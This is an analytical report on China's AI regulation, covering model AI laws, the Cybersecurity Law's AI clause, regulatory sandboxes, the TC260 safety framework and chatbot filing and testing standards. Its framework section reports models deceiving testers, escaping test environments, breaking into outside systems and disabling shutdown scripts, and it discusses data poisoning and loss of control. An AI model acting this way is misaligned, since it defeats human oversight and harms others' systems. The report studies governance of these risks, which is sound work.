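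In a third rule from the same month, the final text was stricter than the draft, so protections for children are not the only exception to the shift towards industry. On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures on ethics review, which require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they start. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", and the final text drops that condition. It also bars an outside review centre from carrying out both the initial review and the extra expert review of the same high-risk project, according to AI Safety in China. The cost is modest because a committee does not have to grow with the number of users, and an institution without the expertise can pay an outside centre to do the review.

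### Three model laws

These texts are all departmental rules. A comprehensive AI law would let the legislature decide which agency is in charge, who pays for harm and whether the state may halt a dangerous project. Three groups of scholars have published drafts of such a law. The drafts have no legal force, but some of the scholars advise the government.

Zhou Hui led the first group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), and Zhang Linghan led the second, at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). Each draft is about 30 pages long and is meant to cover the whole field in one statute. They differ in how they pick out the riskiest systems. The CASS draft uses a "negative list" and requires a permit from anyone who wants to develop or provide a product on it, while others only have to register. The CUPL draft gives extra duties to the developers and providers of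 "critical AI", a class that includes AI in critical infrastructure and very large foundation models. Permits let officials decide before the work goes ahead, whereas the CUPL approach depends more on whether companies carry out their duties.

Scholars at Nanjing University published a third model on 9 April 2026. Their "AI Basic Law" is only 13 pages long and leaves the details to later regulations. It would prohibit uses such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. It would classify uses as high-risk if they affect life, fundamental rights or fields such as policing, education, finance and healthcare. Systems would also be high-risk if they may cause systemic risk through capabilities such as mass dissemination, automated decision-making and "social mobilization". Most of those capabilities concern a system's reach and influence, and the list does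 not mention the ability to help build a weapon or to evade human control. But besides regulating business, the draft would restrict how the state uses AI and give rights to the people whom AI systems affect.

The lead author, Chen Kun, wants three more statutes alongside the basic law, covering risk regulation, the promotion of innovation, and AI in the public sector. AI Safety in China describes the result as much less comprehensive than the European Union's AI Act. Chen's plan would make it easier to pass a law soon, because legislators could agree on principles and argue about the details later. It would also put security and development into separate laws. If the law on innovation passed first, companies could benefit from it for years before the law on risk applied to them.

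### The argument over timing

Zhou thinks China needs an AI law quickly. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025, he describes the present mixture of broad principles, sectoral rules and low-level regulations as weak in practice and unclear about who has authority. He rejects developing first and regulating later because he expects AI to create risks across society. His proposed law would cover an AI system from design to retirement. He also argues that a country with its own AI law will have more influence over international rules.

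Zhou's most unusual proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He cites leading AI scientists who warn that such systems could threaten human survival, and he wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. He calls this a "safety valve" and would attach strict conditions to prevent abuse. The Chinese government could probably stop a project today if its leaders wanted to, but an explicit power would specify which body must decide and the circumstances in which it may act. Zhou sees this as a later step, after the main law.

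Other writers want to wait. In April 2026 state media carried two articles, one arguing that "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law and the other that a systematic law was "not advisable". Their main reason was that a statute would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps". Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, similarly argues in People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life is unrealistic and may stifle the technology.

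Zhi Zhenfeng, a colleague of Zhou's at CASS, makes the fullest case for patience in *Legal Daily*'s *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He says that China has chosen to make rules field by field and to pass a single law when the time is right. In his view, small, quick rules have dealt with real problems such as the abuse of facial recognition, while industries use AI in such different ways that one law for all of them might contain little beyond generalities. He adds that legislators will be able to learn from court cases and local experiments when they draft a national law. He thinks they need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules are working before China passes that law.

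A law full of technical thresholds might be obsolete within a year, so rigidity is a strong objection to it. The objection is much weaker against Zhou's suspension power, because legislators could grant that power without describing any particular technology. Zhi's conditions have a different weakness, which is that nobody can say exactly when legislators understand AI well enough, so people who dislike the law could always ask for more time. Still, Zhi and Zhou disagree less than their views on timing suggest. Zhi wants to move algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law within three to five years, and to clarify who is liable for harm. Zhou wants a law to solve those problems too. He admits that China's lawyers have not reached a consensus.

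### AI clauses in the Cybersecurity Law

While this argument went on, the legislature revised the 2017 Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding an Article 20 on AI that has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under this article, the state supports AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It will also improve ethical norms, strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks, and use AI to manage cybersecurity better.

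Zhi told *Legal Daily* that the new provisions give the healthy development of trustworthy and controllable AI a solid legal basis. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* calls them mainly a policy signal and finds no new binding duties for developers. The law's structure supports the newsletter's reading. Article 20 is in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do, so companies cannot violate it. The article may still help a ministry justify a later rule, which could be what Zhi means by a legal basis.

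The revision let legislators show that they were acting on both development and security without choosing a lead agency, dividing liability between developers and users, or defining what counts as a dangerous model. These hard questions remain open, and settling them is the main reason to have an AI law.

### From the 2026 plans to the November announcement

Official language about an AI law became firmer during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised only to speed up research on AI legislation, and said it should ensure both development and security, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In a work plan published on 11 May, the State Council called for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI". The legislature's standing committee was more cautious in its own plan from the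 same day. It asked the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and said that review of the bill would depend on circumstances. Later that month a vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

The State Council's plan calls for both a comprehensive law and quicker legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, supply-chain security and important uses of AI, so it does not favour Zhou's position over Zhi's. Its phrase "healthy development" also means that the law should help AI grow as well as restrain it.

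At an NDRC press conference on new drivers of growth, held in Beijing on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng said that China would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation during the 15th Five-Year Plan period, according to Xinhua. Wang, a deputy director of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said China would also set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI and support regulatory sandboxes for different fields. Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* adds that officials will review the rules regularly, revise clauses that no longer fit, and give companies transition periods and guidance.

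Some foreign reports present the plan as a response to fears of losing control of AI, including *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, which cites a Bloomberg analysis. Neither Xinhua nor China National Radio mentions loss of control in its report on the briefing. In the radio report, Wang names the risks as algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data, job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots. The report also mentions special protection for minors and the elderly. The standards he announced could also cover loss of control, but the Xinhua and radio reports are poor evidence that it motivated the plan.

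Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next morning that China still had no unified national AI law, and neither Xinhua nor China National Radio gives a date for a bill or for the standards. Wang's description of the law as "foundational" and "comprehensive" also leaves its form undecided, since the first word would suit a short statute like the Nanjing draft and the second sounds more like the two longer drafts.

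Cities are moving sooner. Xiamen and Hangzhou both published draft AI ordinances for comment in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, and both titles refer to promoting the AI industry. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine *Liaowang*, describes local laws as scouts for a more forward-looking national system of AI safety regulation. A city can find out how to share data or subsidise computing power, but it is in a poor position to test rules for a model that people use across the country.

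### Regulatory sandboxes and tolerance for error

The sandboxes in Wang's announcement are supervised trials. A company applies to offer a new product to a limited group of users for a limited time, and the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules while it watches the results. The regulator can stop the trial if something goes wrong. At the end, it may let the product onto the market, ask for changes or decide that the rules need rewriting. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016, and China's central bank has run similar trials of financial technology since the end of 2019.

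For AI, a trial might let two hospitals use a diagnostic system that does not yet meet every requirement, provided that a doctor checks each result. The company learns from real patients and the regulator learns which requirements matter, instead of both having to guess. Sandboxes appeal to officials who have to serve both development and security, because they allow mistakes only in limited settings. Zhi recommends them for this reason, along with a wider policy of tolerating and correcting errors.

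Wang spoke of supporting the construction of AI sandboxes, but the accounts of his briefing do not name one already running. The national programme was therefore still a plan in November 2026, though a city or ministry may have begun its own trial. Companies would have obligations in return for the extra freedom. According to Báo Mới, Wang said that developers and operators must manage risks more strictly and disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. Regulators need these disclosures to learn from failures in a sandbox.

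Sandboxes work best when a mistake is small and reversible, as when a hospital can switch off a bad diagnostic tool. They work less well for releases of model weights, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

A newer draft extends the same tolerance to products already on the market. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, which the NDRC oversees, published draft opinions on data rules for AI. AI companies would have to take reasonable and necessary measures against output that endangers national security, infringes privacy or copyright, or departs from "mainstream values". A company that has obeyed the law and taken such measures could cite this as grounds for reducing or waiving its legal liability, according to the Hong Kong news site etnet (*國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展*, 2026).

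This would reward companies for taking precautions and make their legal risks more predictable. It would also shift some of the losses from AI's mistakes away from companies. If a careful company's model leaks someone's private data and a court waives the company's liability, the victim may have to bear the loss. How often that happens will depend on how courts and regulators define "reasonable", which they have yet to do in this context. According to the law firm Kangxin, the public had until 6 December to comment, which left 11 days to propose changes.

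## The national risk framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

A court or regulator deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions will probably look for a written benchmark, and the broadest one in China is the nonbinding *AI Safety Governance Framework*. TC260 has published it every September since 2024, during the national Cybersecurity Week. The Framework lists the risks of AI, proposes measures against them and advises developers and users.

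It may still influence how regulators treat companies. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed version 3.0 on state television shortly after its release. In excerpts published in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he says that regulators may follow the document when overseeing AI products, and that companies can win users' trust by adopting its advice. In the Chinese transcript, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he more bluntly calls the document a ruler (尺子) that regulators can use to measure a company.

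### Who writes it, and for whom

The CAC guided the work on all three versions, but the drafters come from a much wider group of organisations. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba, Huawei, leading research laboratories and universities in the acknowledgements of version 2.0. For version 3.0, OhmyNews counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies. Because so many organisations contributed, the text is a fair guide to what Chinese specialists can agree on in public, but it is less useful for predicting what the leadership would do if one of these risks became urgent.

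Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the Framework is meant mainly for a domestic audience, although its stated purpose is to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and each version has an official English translation. TC260 released version 2.0 at an event in China rather than waiting a week to present it to a world audience at the UN General Assembly, and the previous version had already led to Chinese standards. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the passages on catastrophic risk are more than diplomacy, since Chinese ministries and developers are expected to use them.

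Version 3.0 has features that suit both domestic and international audiences. TC260 presented it at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, and its principles now name the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in July 2026, as a platform for global rules.

### From a risk to a measure

Xinhua gives the Framework's core logic as "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance". The drafters first sort the risks into classes. They then match technical measures to each class, add measures for governments and other institutions, and finish with practical guidance. The treatment of weapons in TC260's first version shows how these steps fit together:

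1. The list of risks includes the danger that AI will greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.
2. The technical measures tell developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of the training data. They also call for better ways to trace what people finally use an AI system for.
3. The governance measures call for stronger management of these end uses, with special requirements for particular users and situations.
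4. The guidelines address four groups separately, namely developers, service providers, users in key fields and the general public.

This method ensures that most risks get some response, but the response may be too weak. Version 2.0 warns that extremists and terrorists might acquire weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer quote one of the proposed measures, which is again to exclude sensitive data from training, but this doesn't affect documents the model looks up later. Tracing end use or restricting what the model may look up would address this risk more directly.

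### How its content reaches standards

Labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest case of a Framework item becoming an obligation. In September 2024, version 1.0 called for labelling standards covering explicit labels that people can see and implicit ones that software can read. TC260's draft plan of standards followed in January 2025. By October, some of the labelling standards were final and in effect, according to Sheehan and Singer.

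The Framework's guidance on labelling became binding in about a year. Some analysts expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with the comparable risk framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology. Labelling is weaker evidence of the Framework's own influence, however, because deepfake rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had already required some labels. Labelling also helps the CAC control information, which has long been its main concern. A proposal on weapons or loss of control would not have the same support from existing rules and the CAC's priorities.

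Grading is at an earlier stage. After version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on methods for classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Some of the Framework's vocabulary has also appeared in policy. The May 2026 policy on agents sorts risks into inherent, supply-chain and application-derived ones, according to a law-firm guide (Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理*). These categories are similar to the Framework's classes but not identical. The resemblance suggests that the drafters shared ideas, but it does not show which document those ideas came from.

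### The three classes of risk

Inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, including its data and the computers it runs on. TC260 lists 17 of them in version 3.0. One is poor-quality synthetic data (training material generated by another model). If developers mix too much of it into each new training set, the model gets worse at handling rare cases and its errors build up. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker changes what a model learns or looks up. The attacker may tamper with the training data or plant false material on a web page that the model reads months after its release.

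Application risks come from use, whether the user makes a mistake or intends harm. Version 3.0 has a separate group for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a robot, vehicle or other machine. A sudden change in light may cause a robot to misread its surroundings, and in a warehouse fleet its error may spread to other machines. Another group covers cyberattacks. TC260 warns that people can now launch complex attacks with instructions in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail.

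Secondary risks are AI's wider effects on society, which can arise even when systems work as intended. According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 warned that labour would lose value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly. It also warned that people who rely on AI tools may lose the ability to learn, research and create independently.

The framework has changed how it classifies risks. The text of version 1.0 has two classes with 13 entries in each, although Geopolitechs describes it as having three. That version puts effects on employment and social order under application risks. Version 2.0 made secondary risks a separate class.

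The framework's treatment of loss of control has also changed. Version 1.0 listed it under ethics, as a danger that might come "in the future". Version 3.0 still mentions escape from human control when it introduces secondary risks, but it also lists models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or take system permissions without authority among the inherent risks. This suggests that developers should look for and repair these flaws, rather than treating loss of control only as a problem for society as a whole.

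### What each version added

| Version | Classes | Dangers described for the first time or in more depth | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent and application risks | Help with weapons; future loss of control; foreign export controls | Technical and governance measures; advice for four groups |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Adds secondary risks | Flaws and malicious uses that spread through open-source models; weapons knowledge obtained through retrieval; loss of jobs | Five risk levels; a principle on preventing loss of control; principles for trustworthy AI; guidance by stage of the life cycle |
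| 3.0, September 2026 | Keeps three classes, with separate groups for agents and embodied AI | Deceptive or unauthorised behaviour by models; cyberattacks that agents start themselves; self-improving AI; robots | An appendix on managing the risks of agents; boxes on reported incidents |

Some accounts credit a version with material that was already in an earlier one. Sheehan and Singer list weapons misuse among the risks that version 2.0 introduced or developed, but version 1.0 already contained the warning and the advice on training data. Version 2.0 added an explanation of how terrorists might get the knowledge. OhmyNews lists five-level grading among the additions in 3.0, although SESEC had already described the five levels as part of 2.0.

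Open-source risks are a clearer addition. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models. Version 1.0 had warned that flaws in a base model could pass to models built on it. Version 2.0 applied this warning to open-source models and added that criminals could more easily use them to train "malicious models".

The passages on loss of control changed in every version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* compares the first two. In 2024 the drafters wrote that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In 2025 they added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and they made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert interpretation on the CAC's website said the principle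 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also counted this among the most important changes in 2.0, because it made existential risk something policymakers consider.

In 2026 the framework began describing many of the risks as present rather than future. Its entry on deceptive and unauthorised behaviour lists actions that an engineer can observe, such as bypassing a safeguard or refusing an order, and does not mention self-awareness, which nobody knows how to test for. In a box beside the entry, TC260 writes that models have escaped their test environments to improve their scores and broken into real outside systems. It cites industry reports and names no company there, but the description fits the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which The Straits Times attributes to escaped OpenAI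 agents.

Chinese regulators were concerned about the same danger. Outlook India reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real production systems. Version 3.0 of the framework came out two weeks later.

The entry on cyberattacks shows a similar change. Version 1.0 described people using AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords and write malicious code. The new version also describes an agent that receives a legitimate task and, without being asked to, attacks another system to finish it. A filter for malicious requests would miss this because the request was harmless, so the company also has to monitor what the agent does.

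In the preface to 3.0, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should be alert to whether the technology will develop faster than they can foresee or control, or in directions they did not expect. This is a stronger claim than the 2025 warning about a future leap, since it describes a process that has begun, but the preface does not assign work to anyone.

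### Principles for trustworthy AI

Version 2.0 also introduced an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first principle is human control, which designers should build into the critical stages of a system so that people keep the final decision. The Framework suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

These mechanisms work only if the model cooperates or cannot interfere with them. A circuit breaker that cuts the power works whether or not the model cooperates, but a shutdown script that the model can edit gives much less protection. The cases reported in 3.0 include models that altered or disabled such scripts. To be useful, the principle would therefore need to require that the stopping mechanism be outside the model's reach.

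The appendix in version 3.0 also contains political principles. According to OhmyNews, these include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Engineers cannot build that right into a model as they can a circuit breaker, because it concerns relations between governments. Chinese diplomats would probably answer that a country cannot trust a technology that another country can use to put pressure on it. This is a reasonable use of the word "trust", but it makes the principles harder to use as a product specification.

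### The "first priority" sentence

The first sentence of version 3.0's first chapter sets out the document's aims. It gives development and security equal weight (并重), makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and treats preventing safety risks as the "starting point" and the goal (出发点和落脚点).

These statements cannot all be rankings, because if two aims have equal weight, neither comes first. They are easier to reconcile as answers to different questions. On this reading, the country as a whole should pursue innovation, while the governance system exists to prevent risk. Similarly, a city may want more buildings above all else and still have a fire code whose only purpose is to prevent fires. But officials must still decide what to do when the two aims conflict, as they must under the formula itself.

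This wording was not new in 2026, so it does not by itself show a retreat from safety. The English text of version 1.0 already said that China should "prioritize the innovative development of AI", alongside the same commitments to equal emphasis and to preventing risk. After version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer judged that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. They also thought that the detailed work on risks and countermeasures might be giving substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

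The surrounding text has changed since 2024, mostly in the direction of safety. The opening passage now calls for active study of common guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, which version 1.0 did not mention. This is much weaker than a commitment to follow such guidelines. The first principle, which promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, now also covers threats to the survival and development of humanity. Its support for innovation has also become more specific, as it now encourages supervised trials with room for error.

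Wen offered a way to apply the principle when he told state television that the strictness of safety measures should depend on the level of risk, and that officials should not look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This is sensible and would let most harmless products through quickly. But the difficulty then lies in grading the risks, because anyone who wants lighter measures has a reason to argue for a lower grade.

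### Closed models, open models and export controls

In its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 criticises both closed and open models. It says that the company behind a closed model designs the safeguards alone, so outsiders cannot easily audit them, users cannot adjust them, and they may misjudge a situation. It also makes the familiar criticisms of open models, that their safeguards can be removed and that nobody can repair the copies.

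The two criticisms conflict because if users can adjust a safeguard, some will disable it. For example, a hospital might need a model to discuss lethal doses of a drug, but the same change would help a poisoner. The entry combines two different demands, auditing and adjustment. TC260 could avoid the conflict by asking closed developers to let independent testers examine their safeguards without letting every user change them.

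The complaint about closed models partly serves China's national interest. Leading American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies have promoted open weights partly because defenders can inspect and modify them, as The Straits Times notes. The complaint is still fair, and it also applies to Chinese companies that offer a closed service. The criticism of open models goes more against China's interests, which is a reason to take it seriously.

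The entry on foreign export controls, which blames "certain countries", is nearly unchanged from version 1.0. Version 3.0 adds services to the list of things those countries may cut off, which could cover cloud computing or access to foreign models.

TC260 lists export controls among the inherent risks, which makes sense only if the supply chain counts as part of the technology, since a foreign government's decision is not a flaw in a chip. In version 1.0, TC260 also tells Chinese providers to obey export control requirements when they supply models and algorithms abroad. It therefore accepts export controls in general but objects to those that other countries use against the AI supply chain. Its practical advice to developers is to consider the security of their chips, software and data sources, and to fix known vulnerabilities, which would be good practice whoever made the chips.

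### How grading works

Version 1.0 said that systems should be classified and graded, without explaining how. Version 2.0 introduced three factors, which 3.0 keeps:

- **Application scenario:** what people use the system for, and how much harm a failure could do there.
- **Level of intelligence:** how capable the system is.
- **Scale of use:** how widely people use it.

SESEC lists the five resulting risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The upper four resemble the four grades that Chinese emergency law uses for accidents and disasters, so officials would find them familiar.

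Suppose a small clinic uses a model to sort letters from patients. Although the setting is medical, the risk might be low because the task is clerical, mistakes are easy to correct, and few people are affected. The clinic then asks the model to suggest insulin doses, which a doctor checks. A wrong suggestion could injure someone, so the application scenario raises the risk, perhaps to moderate. Next, the clinic connects the model to insulin pumps and lets it change doses by itself. The system has to plan and act without a doctor, so the level of intelligence also raises the risk, perhaps to considerable. If 2,000 hospitals adopt the same system, one faulty update could harm thousands of patients in a night, and a regulator might call the risk major.

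The grades in this example are guesses, because neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer describe a formula for combining the factors. Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wants the regulators of each sector to adapt it, so a health regulator could decide how much a doctor's approval lowers the grade. This works well for hospitals and banks, whose regulators can recognize a failure, but less well for a general-purpose model, which may be used in every sector and doesn't belong to a particular one.

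A more serious problem is that two of the three factors concern how a system is used, so a frontier model that a company is still testing may look safer than it is because it has no public application and few users. Yet the incidents in version 3.0 include models that broke out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Averaging the three factors would give such a model a moderate grade, while grading by the highest factor would put it near the top because of its capability. Version 3.0's grading principle follows the three factors with the word 等, which here means "and others", so regulators could add the ability to carry out a cyberattack or to evade oversight as a separate factor.

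The May 2026 policy on agents attaches consequences to risk grades. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk fields such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields can regulate themselves.

Companies may also need simpler tests than "level of intelligence". In the second part of its guide, Mondaq suggests sorting a company's agents into four levels by what they can do. An agent that only reads and summarises documents is at the lowest level, one that drafts emails for a person to send is at the second, and one that handles customers' personal data or several internal systems is at the third. Agents that can pay money, approve credit or otherwise seriously affect someone's rights are at the highest. Two people would probably give the same agent the same level, because they only have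 to check which actions it can take.

### Which measures someone could check

A measure is checkable if an outsider could find out whether a company has carried it out. It needs a clear action or result, a threshold if compliance is a matter of degree, and someone responsible for it. The table applies this test to measures in version 1.0, taken from its text, and in version 2.0, taken from accounts by Sheehan and Singer and by Geopolitechs.

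| Measure | Version | What an inspector could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI output explicitly and implicitly | 1.0 | Whether the output and the file carry labels | Little, since later standards supply the details |
| Exclude sensitive weapons data from training | 1.0 and 2.0 | Whether the data contain particular documents | A definition of "sensitive" and access to the data |
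| Register systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity | 1.0 | Whether a system is on the register | The threshold and the body that keeps the register |
| Be able to return to an earlier version | 2.0 | Whether the company can do so in a drill | A time limit |
| Install circuit breakers or one-click control | 2.0 | Whether the switch stops the system | A definition of "extreme situations" and the person who must act |
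| Strengthen assessment of flaws that spread from open-source models | 2.0 | Nothing specific | An assessor, a method and a standard |
| Constantly improve explainability | 1.0 | Nothing specific | A way to measure improvement |

The measures that are easiest to check are ordinary good practice in software. Geopolitechs mentions others from version 2.0, such as keeping logs and checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, among more than 30 recommendations. The measures for severe risks are understandably vaguer, with the partial exception of the circuit breaker, because engineers have decades of experience with logs and very little with models that try to deceive them. As a result, a company could follow all the checkable advice and still know little about whether its model is dangerous.

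The registration proposal would have gone furthest because a threshold for computing and reasoning capacity could cover a powerful model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas filing applies to services offered to the public. TC260 did not give a number for this threshold in version 1.0. A number based on computing power would have been easy to check but would soon have become outdated, and a test of reasoning ability would have needed an agreed benchmark. Without either, a developer cannot tell from the proposal whether it has to register.

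Responsibility became harder to trace in version 2.0. The first version had separate guidance for developers, providers and users. TC260 replaced this with guidance for each stage in the life of a system, and version 3.0 uses four stages: research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use. SESEC thinks this leaves fewer gaps in governance, and the stages match the way companies make products. But several companies may take part in one stage. If a bank deploys an open model that one firm trained and another modified, all three could blame each other when the safeguards fail. The principles of version 3.0 do include clear responsibilities for developers, providers and users, so sector rules could divide the work more precisely.

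The largest gap is in testing. After the release of 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that compliance testing was incomplete. According to China Central Television, he said China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of a model's guardrails. His centre helped draft the document, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks.

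## Testing and registration before public release

Part of the system that Li describes already exists for public chatbots. Before launch, a company tests its own model and submits the results to the CAC, which decides whether to add the service to a public list. This filing procedure (备案) works as a permit, although its Chinese name suggests a simple notification.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

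A Shanghai start-up that has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot must first find out whether it has to file. The law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) explains that Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise society. That test is vague, but a chatbot that anyone can ask about the news would almost certainly meet it.

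*What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, explains that a company must file if it developed, fine-tuned or separately deployed the model it uses. If its app only calls a model that has already completed filing, it needs a lighter procedure called registration (登记). The start-up could therefore avoid the full filing if its chatbot only called Alibaba's Qwen, but it would then depend on Alibaba.

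Since the start-up has its own model, it has to assess its training data, the model's answers and the safeguards around the service. It can do this itself or hire an outside assessor. In February 2024, TC260 issued the technical document TC260-003, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document required a separate verdict on each provision. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative had to sign the report together with the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance. If the company failed a provision, it could show that another measure worked equally well, or describe how it planned to meet the requirement later.

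The start-up sends its filing documents to the CAC's Shanghai office, under the city rules that Mok (2024) reports in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, provincial offices pass such filings to the national CAC, which publishes a number for each service whose filing succeeds. The guide treats the algorithm filing as a separate procedure with its own self-assessment report. The rules on recommendation algorithms let a company complete that filing up to ten working days after its service starts, so only the model filing delays a launch.

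After launch, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page. It also has to monitor the service, handle complaints and have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after important updates. The start-up carries out these repeat assessments itself, and the national standard doesn't define an "important" update.

### How many services have filed

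By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table's earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for 2025, Sabio for June 2026, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) for August 2026.

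| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025, 40 a month in the first half of 2026, and 64 a month from July to October. The 133 newest filings include three for services that run on phones and one for a service that simulates human interaction. ABC Color points out that the number of filings doesn't equal the number of models or companies.

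The CAC does not appear to publish a usual waiting time, or how many applications it rejects or companies withdraw. IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) dates the filing of Apple's AI service to 8 July 2026 and gives a filing number that contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the date Apple applied, the process took almost 13 months. But IT之家 does not explain them, and a large American company's wait is a poor guide to a Chinese start-up's.

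### What the national standard tests

The standard GB/T 45654-2025 developed out of TC260-003. The authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, a month later than China Media Project's account suggests, and it took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) provides the full text in English.

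Its 31 risks fall into five classes:

- **"Socialist core values" (8 risks):** subversion of state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and other banned content.
- **Discrimination (9):** ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and other grounds.
- **Commercial violations (5):** including copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets and unfair competition.
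- **Violations of other people's rights (7):** including privacy, personal information, reputation, and physical or mental health.
- **Unreliable content (2):** grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers, where the service is for a sensitive use such as medicine, finance or critical infrastructure.

The tests start with the training data. A company must sample each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of a source is illegal or "unhealthy" material, the company may not train on it. The company must then filter the data it has collected and sample the filtered data.

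To test the model, the company writes at least 2,000 questions and updates them every month. It needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two classes and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that the model should answer.

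| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
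| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

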